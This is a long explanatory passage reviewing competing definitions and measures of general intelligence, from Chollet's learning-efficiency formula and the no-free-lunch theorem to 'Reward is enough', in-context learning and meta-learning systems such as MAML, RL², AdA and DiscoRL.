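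Gurevich finds a similar problem in Chollet's formula. Suppose generalisation difficulty is 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, it becomes 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task goes from trivial to extremely hard. The effect is small when the solution is long compared with the added length. If difficulty is 40,000 bits divided by 100,000, adding 100 bits to each raises it only from 0.4 to about 0.401. Gurevich also accepts that evaluators could, in principle, agree on one language with little built-in information. He thinks learning efficiency is a real manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the algorithmic mathematics adds much to the idea.

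### Bennett's alternative

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that both measures score software as if it were a mind separate from its body. The same program can succeed or fail depending on its hardware and the world that hardware acts on. He proposes to treat the program, hardware and world together, and defines one system as more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and others as well. His definition of a task includes a purpose and a means of fulfilling it, so he takes adaptability to include how much data and energy a system needs. For example, learning a game in a hundred rounds on a small battery could count as a different task from learning it in a million rounds in a data centre.

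This definition needs no task weights or measure of complexity, but it leaves most pairs of systems unranked. A system that plays chess and Go is more adaptable than one that only plays chess, but neither can be compared with a system that only reads X-rays. Even a system that could learn a thousand tasks would not rank above the X-ray reader unless reading X-rays was one of them. Researchers could use the definition to recognise a clear improvement, but it would rarely help them choose between two different designs.

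Bennett also questions whether simplicity is the right guide to generalisation. He prefers the hypothesis that restricts behaviour least while still meeting the requirements. In experiments on binary arithmetic, this choice improved the rate of generalisation by 110–500% compared with choosing the simplest hypothesis. Binary arithmetic is a small domain, so the result does not show which rule would work better for robots or language models.

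### Evolution and pretraining

To compare how efficiently a baby and a large language model learn, evaluators have to decide when learning starts. A newborn has learned almost nothing, but evolution has been shaping its brain for hundreds of millions of years. A large language model has read an enormous amount of text before a user shows it a new puzzle.

In Chollet's formula, relevant information already in the system when the training phase starts counts as priors, and relevant information it receives afterwards counts as experience. If the phase starts when a model meets the puzzle, whatever relevant information it retained from pretraining (the earlier training on general data) counts as priors, and the formula ignores how much data it took to learn it. If the phase starts before pretraining, the same information counts as experience, and material that the model needed to see many times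 can count many times. The same model may therefore get very different scores depending on where the phase starts. Similarly, an adult's efficiency at learning a new card game looks very different if experience is counted from birth.

Chollet treats evolution as a source of priors. He relies on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that humans are born with basic assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and geometry. Other primates share many of these assumptions. He argues that evolution can't have added much knowledge specific to humans, because it passes information into DNA very slowly and only about features of the world that stay the same for a long time. He therefore wants tests that assume only Core Knowledge, and he designed ARC this way.

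Taken strictly, his rules would exclude most current models. He writes that nobody should use such a test on a system with more extensive priors than the test assumes, and a pretrained language model clearly has them. Testing one anyway can usefully show how well it handles unfamiliar puzzles with everything it knows, but it doesn't compare learning efficiency on equal terms.

It is also hard to decide which priors a measure of intelligence should control for. Chollet wants to control for innate knowledge of the world but not for innate ways of learning, because he thinks the latter are intelligence itself. His formula, however, counts anything in the initial system that helps to specify the solution, including the learning procedure. A very general procedure would contain little information about any particular solution, so in practice it may add little to the count, but Chollet admits that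 the boundary between knowledge and ways of learning is partly subjective. The brain's navigation system, for example, could count as knowledge of space or as a specialised way of learning about it.

When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model captures, since the everyday idea of intelligence covers too much for any single model. Chollet claims only that his definition can guide research, not that it is the one true definition. By that standard, the definition should be judged on whether systems that score well are more useful in unfamiliar situations, which mathematics cannot show.

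### No free lunch

Every definition so far depends on a choice of tasks. Some researchers think this is unavoidable because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, no learning or optimisation method beats the others on average if all possible problems count equally.

For example, a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of zeros and ones and has to guess the third. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, the rule "repeat the last digit" is right half the time, and so is "switch to the other digit". Every other rule does equally well, because after any two digits a zero and a one are equally likely.

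If 000 and 111 instead each turn up 40% of the time, and the other six sequences share the remaining 20% equally, "repeat the last digit" is right about 87% of the time and "switch" about 13%. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because its condition isn't met. "Repeat the last digit" does much better because it fits the two most common sequences.

The theorem rules out learning without assumptions and a learner that is best at every possible problem. It allows a learner that does well across a very wide range of problems with something in common, but whether such a learner exists depends on how much structure the problems share. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the theorem's condition by giving simple environments more weight. Chollet concludes that people learn efficiently because they are born with good assumptions about the world, and that any measure of intelligence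 must therefore specify the tasks it covers.

### Whether human intelligence is general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way and that AGI is therefore a poor goal. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and seeing. Chess feels harder to people than these skills, but it is easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that he is objectively good at chess, because ordinary computers can run programs that play far better. They say people call themselves general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

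The chess example shows that human skill has a low ceiling in some fields, but it is weaker evidence that people can learn only a narrow range of things. Carlsen loses to a chess program, but he can learn to cook, drive and speak another language, and the program can't. Someone who uses "general" to mean broad does not have to claim that people are the best at anything.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure progress towards SAI by how fast a system acquires new skills. They think this is more practical than testing every skill separately, because the list of possible skills is endless. They consider their definition close to Chollet's, but they reject his use of human intelligence as the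 benchmark and his description of it as general.

Goldfeder and colleagues' goal is no less ambitious than AGI, since it covers everything people can do and more, and requires superhuman results. It also has the same problem with scope as Chollet's formula. Tasks outside human ability must have "utility", which they leave undefined. They say the exact definition hardly affects their argument, but it would affect the measurements. If one system learns laboratory work faster and another learns office work faster, an evaluator can't say which is more adaptable without deciding how much each kind of work matters.

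Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no AI can be good at everything computable. The theorem alone doesn't rule out an AI that is good at the tasks that matter, so they add an argument about resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. The argument would succeed if every task needed its own share in advance, but a system that learns can wait until a task arrives and reuse what it learned from similar ones. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and point out that it can harm performance when the tasks conflict. Experiments are needed to find out how often each happens.

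Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X to LeCun's view in December 2025. He accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and called brains "extremely general". According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis argues that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that under those limits a brain can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

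Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. A cheap laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, and a program that tried every possible solution would eventually find any solution it could check. Neither would be intelligent in Chollet's sense, because learning efficiency is about what a system can do with limited resources.

But counting all possible functions sets an impossible standard. With only 20 yes-or-no inputs there are about a million combinations, and a function can assign yes or no to each of them independently. Almost all of these functions have no pattern, so a learner would have to see nearly every case to learn one. Failing to learn one from a few examples therefore doesn't show that the learner is specialised. A fairer test of human generality would measure how many problems with some learnable structure people can master in a reasonable time.

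Hassabis defines AGI by human abilities rather than by the Turing-machine standard. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as requiring all human cognitive capabilities, up to inventing a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, along with physical skills. Chollet's scope is also human, but Hassabis describes what a system can do, not how efficiently it learns. LeCun emphasizes learning. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), he thinks a system shows intelligence by solving new problems without prior training. He argues that current language models lack this intelligence and is working on an alternative.

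Researchers still disagree about the practical question of whether to build one broad system or many specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry, and cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as proof of what specialisation can achieve. AlphaFold is good evidence that a specialised product can be extremely useful. But a machine that could learn to make a protein specialist one week and a laundry specialist the next would have a broad ability to learn, even if neither specialist could do the other's job.

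## The case that general intelligence follows from ordinary training objectives

Chollet and Voss expect task-specific goals to produce narrow systems. Other researchers expect a simple training objective, such as earning reward or predicting text, to produce general abilities if the system pursues it in a varied enough setting. They argue that a system would need general abilities to do well in such a setting, so developers don't need a formula for intelligence or even an agreed definition of it.

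### Reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) presents the boldest form of this view, proposing that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. The four DeepMind researchers work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. In a real forest, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose and remember hiding places, and bluff other squirrels about where the nuts are. Another example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. It needs language to predict future mess from what people say, and social skills to persuade small children to make less mess. In both cases, the goal is simple, but the environment makes it hard to achieve.

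Silver and colleagues also think the choice of reward may hardly matter. They imagine an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. It could start by learning to tell pebbles apart and find beaches, then go on to study the tides, recruit helpers, invent machinery and found a pebble-collecting company.

Fast learning would be a by-product too. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has learned anything, so some knowledge has to be innate. But an early human could be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might later go blind, take up farming or live through a war. Nobody could be born with all the knowledge these lives require. To collect a lot of reward in such a world, an agent must therefore be able to learn, and an animal that finds a new kind of tree every day has to learn quickly. If this is right, Chollet's learning efficiency will emerge without being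 the training objective.

Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, which was rewarded at Go only for winning. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned them all together and found new opening sequences. This supports the claim that one reward can produce many abilities, but AlphaZero's were all abilities at Go. Silver and colleagues accept that their examples are far narrower than the natural world.

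In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), the AI researcher Herbert Roitblat objects that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The hypothesis is hard to refute because, if an agent fails to develop some ability, a supporter can always say that its environment wasn't rich enough or that its learning method was too weak. To make it testable, supporters would have to specify the environment and the expected abilities before training starts.

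### Narrow objectives and broad systems

Whether or not the full hypothesis is true, the argument shows that a narrow training objective need not produce a narrow system, because breadth can come from the data or the environment. Suppose developers train one model to predict the next symbol in records of chess games, and another to predict the next symbol in text from across the web. Both use the same formula for the loss, but the first model can only write chess moves, while the second may be able to translate, summarise, write programs and discuss chess.

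Training a language model on one objective therefore doesn't necessarily limit it to one task. It doesn't guarantee generality either, since the chess model has the same objective and remains narrow.

A lookup table like Chollet's could not solve text prediction. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{47}$ possible ten-token sequences. Almost every long passage is new, so a model that predicts new text well must generalise to some extent. How far it generalises beyond the kinds of text it trained on is a separate question.

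### How predicting text can teach a model to recognise tasks

Web text contains translations, quizzes, recipes, proofs and arguments, usually without a label for each. To predict what comes next, a model has to work out what sort of text it is reading. If $k$ stands for a possible task, such as "translate into French", an ideal predictor calculates

$$P(\text{next}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{text so far}) \times P(\text{next} \mid k, \text{text so far})$$

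In words, it judges how likely each task is from the text so far, and then combines the predictions that go with each one.

Suppose the training text includes many untitled word lists, of which 90% pair English words with Spanish ones and 10% pair them with French ones. One list begins with "sea, mer". The next line starts with "dog", and the model has to predict "chien". Even when a list is certain to be French, the model gives the right word a probability of only 0.8, because the list may use a synonym or contain a mistake.

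A model that ignores the first line has to rely on how common each kind of list is, so it gives "chien" a probability of $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. The usual loss for text prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Here, the loss is $-\log_2 0.08 \approx 3.6$ bits.

A model that uses the first line can do much better. If "mer" follows "sea" in 80% of French lists and 0.1% of Spanish ones, the probability that this list is French becomes

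$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.001} \approx 0.99$$

The model now gives "chien" a probability of about 0.79, and its loss falls to 0.34 bits. Training lowers the average loss, so it favours parameters that let the model work out the task from earlier lines, even though nobody specified that ability as a goal.

After training, a user can take advantage of it. Someone types a few English words with their French equivalents, adds another English word, and the model completes the pattern. This is in-context learning, in which a system picks up a task from its input while its parameters stay the same. (Developers can also train for it deliberately, using meta-learning.)

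The calculation describes an ideal predictor and doesn't prove that training a real network will produce one. It also assumes that the model already knows French, so the model only has to recognize a familiar task from the example. If the second column were in an invented language, the model would have to learn something new from the earlier lines alone.

### What models have picked up from examples

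The best-known early evidence came from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained it to predict text, then tested it on dozens of tasks by putting instructions and examples in its input. It got about 34% of three-digit addition problems right without examples and about 80% with fifty. They searched the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

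Fifty sums are probably too few to teach addition from nothing. More likely, the examples helped GPT-3 recognise the task and the format, and it relied on arithmetic it had learned in training. Even with examples, it got only about 9% of five-digit additions right, whereas a person who understands the method can apply it to longer numbers. GPT-3 could do a much broader range of tasks than its objective suggests, but its abilities were uneven.

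Experiments from 2025 had mixed results on what later models can learn this way. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues taught models invented facts either by further training or by putting the facts in the input. The models often drew a wider range of conclusions from facts in the input, including simple reversals such as inferring "B is less dangerous than A" from "A is more dangerous than B". In-context learning can therefore involve more than copying a pattern, and for some purposes it generalises better than changing the parameters.

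In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, Adrian de Wynter argues, with reservations, that models do learn from examples in a prompt. He varied the prompt's wording, the number of examples, and how far the test questions differed from the examples. With more examples, models did better, and the choice of model and wording mattered less. But models did well on some tasks and badly on others that were formally similar, and they were sensitive to differences between the examples and the test questions. He concludes that their ability to learn unseen tasks from examples is limited.

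### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a co-author of "Reward is enough", had already made a historical case for simple, general methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He finds a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a general method that uses more computing power.

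He finds the pattern in chess and Go, where large-scale search beat programs built around human understanding of the games. In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants programmed in facts about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical methods that needed much more computation, and they won. In computer vision, neural networks later replaced programs that looked for edges and other shapes chosen by researchers.

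Sutton wants agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and Chollet also objects to crediting a machine with its developers' discoveries. But Chollet thinks Deep Blue shows that a machine can win at chess without being intelligent, while Sutton thinks it shows the power of search, a method that works on many other problems.

They also disagree about innate knowledge, which Chollet considers part of why people learn quickly. Sutton warns against building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, because the world is too complicated for them. He would build in only methods that let a system find such ideas for itself.

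Sutton selected only successes, all from fields where researchers could collect recordings or images in bulk or let programs play against themselves. His lesson also depends on computation becoming cheaper, which doesn't shorten clinical trials or produce more examples of a rare disease. Where data is scarce, a method that learns from little of it may be worth more than one that can use unlimited computation.

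### The era of experience

By 2025, the broadest AI systems were language models, which learned mainly from human text rather than through the kind of training that "Reward is enough" recommends. Agents that did learn from reward, such as AlphaZero, remained narrow. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) acknowledge that game-playing agents never made the leap from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones, and that human data offered a solution because it contains examples of a huge variety of tasks.

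In their view, a system that imitates people can become competent at many things, but it can't go far beyond what people already know. They want future agents to keep the breadth of language models and regain AlphaZero's ability to make its own discoveries. Such an agent would learn continuously over months or years, instead of starting over with each conversation.

The system would get what Silver and Sutton call "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of its actions. If an expert scores a cake recipe just by reading it, the system can never learn that a strange-looking recipe is better than the expert thinks, but it can if people bake the cake and report how it tasted. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, or a language tutor from exam results.

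AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, and generated another hundred million by working with software that checks proofs. This is good evidence that experience can take a system beyond its human data in a field where a computer can quickly check every step. But a health assistant that tries a new exercise plan may have to wait months to find out whether it worked.

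AlphaProof also benefited from human examples at the start, so it doesn't settle whether agents need them. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that starting with human knowledge isn't bad in principle, but that in practice researchers become attached to this approach and lose to people with more scalable methods. He expects language models to be overtaken in the same way. Earlier in the interview, Patel had presented the opposing view that imitation gives a model reasonable first attempts, some of which succeed, and that developers can then use those successes to train it from experience.

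Silver's London company now wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining, according to Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, which is investing in the company. If the company succeeded, its system would be much stronger evidence for "Reward is enough" than AlphaZero, because the system's breadth could not have come from human text.

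### Can one reward cover everything?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute that a single number can represent everything an intelligent agent has to care about. They accept that maximizing a single reward could produce some abilities, including learning and imitation. But they argue that most decisions outside board games involve conflicting goals, and that adding them together with fixed weights can make some good compromises impossible to find.

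Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three plans:

| Plan | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | 0 |
| Crawl | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

If the reward is a weighted average of speed and safety, the compromise always scores 4. Rushing scores 10 times the weight on speed, and crawling scores 10 times the weight on safety. Since the weights add up to 1, at least one is 0.5 or more, so one of the extreme plans always scores at least 5. So no choice of weights will make the robot choose the compromise, even if its owner prefers it.

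This is a problem for weighted averages, but developers can use other formulas. They could set the reward to the lower of the two scores, which is still a single number, and the compromise would get the highest reward. Vamplew and colleagues give a better example, strict priorities such as "never give up any safety for speed". When both quantities can vary continuously, no single number can represent such a priority exactly.

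Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with only one reward will struggle if its goals change. For example, an agent that has learned from a combined score for food and water has no record of which actions produced water. If water suddenly becomes much more important, an agent that tracked the two separately could adjust almost at once. Silver and colleagues would answer that a rich environment already contains such changes, so an agent that collects a lot of reward over its lifetime must learn to keep track. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a system could develop several internal rewards from a single external one, as animals did under evolution, but they think it is more practical to design them in.

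A related claim, the reward hypothesis, is that any goal amounts to maximising the total of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which this is true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude goals involving values that a person can't compare or trade off against each other.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward can depend only on the current situation. For example, a robot is allowed to go around a circular track in either direction, as long as it never turns back. If always going left and always going right both earn the highest possible reward, then left and right must be equally good at every point, so a robot that keeps changing direction will do just as well.

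None of this refutes "Reward is enough". Silver and colleagues distinguish their claim from the reward hypothesis. Their claim requires only that one goal can produce intelligence, not that a reward can express every goal. The pebble collector might become intelligent even if no reward could express what its owner wanted. But the owner would still need a way to get its help with anything other than pebbles. Silver and Sutton suggest using a separate network to turn the user's request into a reward, and correcting it with the user's feedback. They admit that this doesn't guarantee the agent will do what people want.

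### Imitation and unfamiliar tasks

Besides objecting to the limits of human data, Sutton told Patel that language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, not what would happen if they acted. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction has no effect on the world. Patel answered that models trained with reinforcement learning seem to have goals, such as solving a maths problem, and had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed about maths but thought the physical world was different, because an agent there has to learn from experience what its actions lead to.

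They also disagreed about whether models learn while people use them. Patel mentioned models that notice a mistake halfway through a problem and try another approach. Sutton said that models make no changes when something unexpected happens. That is usually true if he means their parameters, but his paper with Silver counts adapting to feedback in context as learning from experience. Sutton and Silver's complaint that little or nothing carries over from one conversation to the next is more persuasive.

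"Reward is enough" illustrates how imitation could fail with the example of squirrels collecting nuts. A large dataset of their behavior probably won't show a system how to build a nut harvester. Human text is much richer, since it includes engineering manuals, and a model can combine ideas that no single writer put together. The example shows that some solutions lie outside any dataset, but not how often this matters in practice.

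In November 2025, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He thinks they resemble a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career for a second student who practises for only 100 hours and does nearly as well. Sutskever also described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains.

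He suspects that companies make the problem worse by designing training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. This is Chollet's worry about measurement, applied to models that already have broad abilities. These companies no longer rely on a simple objective, so the problem doesn't show that a simple objective can't produce generality.

Sutskever's comparison is informal and concerns the models of late 2025. Testing both models and people on unfamiliar games can measure the gap between them more directly. Sutskever also says that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply. Evolution may explain some of the difference. He thinks emotions, for instance, could be a built-in guide to whether a decision is going well.

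### What "enough in principle" leaves out

A method can be enough to produce general intelligence and still be far too slow. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience their agents would need, and they accept that learning can fail in specially constructed environments.

Suppose an agent has to make twenty decisions in a row, each with two options, and earns a reward only if it gets all of them right. Choosing at random, it will succeed about once in $2^{20}$ attempts, or one in a million. Until it first succeeds, it learns nothing about which choices were good. If it instead finds out after each decision whether it chose correctly, it needs at most two tries per decision, or forty in total. The agent is maximising reward in both cases, but a physical robot could practically learn the task only with feedback after each decision.

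Researchers can provide such intermediate signals. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, so a chess program can learn from losing a piece without waiting to lose the game. Sutskever thinks developers could achieve the same results without value functions, but more slowly. Silver and colleagues say an agent can also learn to predict its environment and plan ahead, or learn by watching others.

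Researchers choosing between these methods have to compare how much experience each one needs, so learning efficiency can be their research target even when reward is the training objective. A team building the pebble collector would reward it only for pebbles, but would prefer a version that learned to find them in a week over one that took a thousand years.

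## Training a system to learn efficiently

The team building the pebble collector could also make fast learning the training objective, so that training adjusts a system's parameters to make it a better learner. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

### Two loops

Meta-learning runs one learning process inside another. In the inner loop, the system learns a single task, such as telling five kinds of bird apart, from a little experience. The outer loop measures how well the system does on that task after learning, then adjusts what the system started with so that the next inner loop will go better. This repeats over many tasks, with each task used the way a single example is used in ordinary training.

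If the system gets $k$ examples of each task, the outer loop looks for the lowest value of

$$J(\theta) = \underset{T \sim p(T)}{\mathrm{Avg}} \; L_T\big(\theta^{T}_{k}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the learner's parameters before it is trained on a given task, and $\theta^{T}_{k}$ for the same parameters after training on $k$ examples of task $T$. $L_T$ is the error on new examples of the task, so memorising the first $k$ doesn't lower it. $p(T)$ is the distribution of tasks, which gives the probability of each one.

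In 2002, Voss thought that no known function measured general intelligence on a single scale. This function measures something close to learning efficiency, but only for the tasks in $p(T)$, which the designer has to choose. The designer also has to decide which errors count. Two learners might have these average errors:

| | After 1 example | After 2 examples | After 3 examples | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
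| Learner A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Learner B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With $k = 3$, the formula ranks learner A higher because it counts only the final error. If the designer adds up the errors along the way, learner B scores much better. A company that trains an image classifier before releasing it may not care about early mistakes and would want A, but the owner of a robot that breaks a plate with every mistake would want B. Both are reasonable meanings of "efficient", and the two best-known early methods of deep meta-learning use different ones.

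### A starting point that is easy to adjust

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, chose the final error. In their method, MAML, the inner loop is ordinary gradient descent. For one step on task $i$, the new parameters are

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

where $\nabla L_i(\theta)$ is the slope of the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer loop looks for the starting point $\theta$ that makes the sum of the losses after this step, $\sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$, as small as possible.

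A toy example shows how this differs from training on all the tasks together. The model has one parameter, $\theta$. Its loss is $\theta^2$ on one task and $2(\theta - 3)^2$ on another, so the best values are 0 and 3. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the two losses, which gives $\theta = 2$ and a total loss of $4 + 2 = 6$. With a step size of 0.25, one gradient step on the first task moves $\theta$ from 2 to 1, where that task's loss is 1. One step on the second task instead moves $\theta$ from 2 to 3, where that task's loss is 0.

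MAML would start from $\theta = 0$ instead, where the sum of the losses is 18, three times as high. But the first task needs no change from there, and the slope on the second is so steep that one step takes the parameter from 0 to 3. After learning, both losses are zero. A system that starts at 0 learns better but performs worse before it learns, so a developer who tested only untrained performance would reject it.

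Finn and colleagues tested MAML on classifying images from one or a few examples of each class, and it matched or beat the best methods of the time on two benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, it gave agents a much better start than ordinary pretraining on the same range of tasks. The method needs extra computation because the outer loop must compute how a change in the starting point would alter the result of the inner step. People still have to pick the step sizes, the number of examples and the tasks, so MAML doesn't remove the hidden human choices that Kriuk wants to eliminate.

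### Learning without changing the parameters

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) addressed how slowly agents learned video games. The leading system of the time needed nearly 40 days of continuous play to master an Atari game, while a human player in the same research needed two hours. The paper attributed this gap mostly to the agents' lack of a good prior. An agent that starts with random parameters has to rebuild its knowledge of the world for every game.

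They trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory forward in time. The network attempts the same task several times in a row and keeps its memory between attempts. It receives its past actions and rewards as input, so it can remember that it went left last time and found nothing. When the task changes, the memory is erased. Between batches of tasks, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total reward over all attempts at a task, including the early ones. This corresponds to adding up the errors, as learner B's supporters would.

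*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, explains why such an objective encourages exploration even though the objective doesn't mention it. An agent that quickly learns how a task works can collect more reward in every later attempt. A language model can learn tasks from its input in a similar way, but this ability is a by-product of predicting text, whereas in RL² the developers train for it.

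Duan and colleagues tested the idea on slot machines that each pay out with a different, unknown probability. A player has to try several machines to find a good one, but pulls on bad machines win less often. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, random choices won 5.0 times on average. The trained network won 6.7 times, as often as the best strategy designed by mathematicians. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it won about 439 times, compared with 464 for the Gittins index, a strategy with strong theoretical guarantees.

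To find out why the network fell behind on the longer problem, the researchers trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins strategy, and it performed as well as the original. The network could therefore represent a better way of learning, but the outer loop had failed to find it. RL² also fell behind on small random decision problems, where it beat every hand-designed method tested when it had 10 attempts but did worse than the best of them at 100. Making learning efficiency the objective doesn't ensure that training will achieve it.

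These agents learn quickly because they have already learned what the tasks have in common. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, a review of how such networks can model the mind, describes meta-training as giving a network a "prior" over tasks and notes a formal connection with Bayesian inference. Chollet's formula would count that prior against the system, but whether it should count depends on when the evaluator starts counting the system's training.

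### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

The slot-machine experiments left open whether the approach would work in a world with walls, objects and a first-person camera. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the Adaptive Agent (AdA), DeepMind's attempt to make it work in one. The team trained AdA in XLand, a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task has a goal and some rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together and leave a purple cube. The agent often can't see some of the rules, so it has to experiment. It gets a reward only while the goal is satisfied.

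In training, AdA got up to six attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task and kept its memory between them, as in RL². Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach it anything, so the team used an automatic curriculum. One version compared the agent's scores with those of an agent that did nothing, and discarded tasks that didn't meet a set of conditions. Another kept an archive of the tasks on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of what was possible. Both worked far better than choosing tasks at random. The type of memory also mattered, since a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, could adapt in this world but a plain recurrent network couldn't.

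The team then tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution. It improved with more attempts on over 80% of them, with no change to its parameters. On first attempts, it did as well as an agent trained only on single attempts, so training it to adapt had not made it worse at the start. On another 30 tasks, designed by hand, the scores of AdA and of human players rose at about the same rate. Lag may have lowered some of the human scores, but the comparison is mainly about how fast the scores improved.

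AdA could solve a new problem within minutes after extensive training. The single-agent version drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks and trained for 100 billion steps. If a step is one of the agent's observations, of which it makes 7.5 per second, that is roughly 420 years of experience. The team sometimes uses "steps" and "frames" interchangeably, and if a step is one frame, the total is about 105 years. The team describes the human players as trained, and they also brought years of real-world experience.

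Scaling up training made AdA a better learner. It did better on unseen tasks when trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, and larger networks gained more from the bigger pool. Larger networks also needed less experience to reach a given score, but each step used more computation, so the largest network wasn't always the best choice for a fixed amount of computation. As with an inner loop, an outer loop that needs less data can still waste computation.

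### Learning the learning rule

MAML's inner loop uses gradient descent, a rule that people wrote, but developers can also have the outer loop find the rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) trained a rule on toy environments and found that agents using it could learn Atari games to a respectable level, even though it was discovered without them. Human-designed algorithms usually estimate how much reward will follow from a situation, and the discovered rule included its own learned substitute for this estimate.

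A larger version, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* five years later. Its learning rule is a neural network, according to the team's summary, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). The network takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and calculates what the agent should have predicted and done. The agent then adjusts its parameters to move closer to those targets. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so the outer loop can determine what is worth predicting. Several turned out to signal upcoming events such as large rewards.

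The rule starts out random. A large population of agents uses it, each in its own environment, and the outer loop calculates how to change the rule so that the agents perform better. If the agents have limited time to learn, a rule that helps them learn faster will raise their scores, but the outer loop does not measure learning speed directly.

The team discovered the first full version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, then added two more sets of environments to produce Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), none of which had been used to discover either rule. Both rules worked on these games, and across the team's benchmarks DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best human-designed algorithms. Using more environments, and more varied ones, produced a stronger rule.

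This is better evidence of general learning ability than AdA's results, because the new games look different and offer different actions. A new agent using Disco103 starts with no knowledge of Sokoban and has to train on it from scratch. Disco103 supplies only a good way to train, which Chollet would be more inclined to call intelligence than a stock of useful facts.

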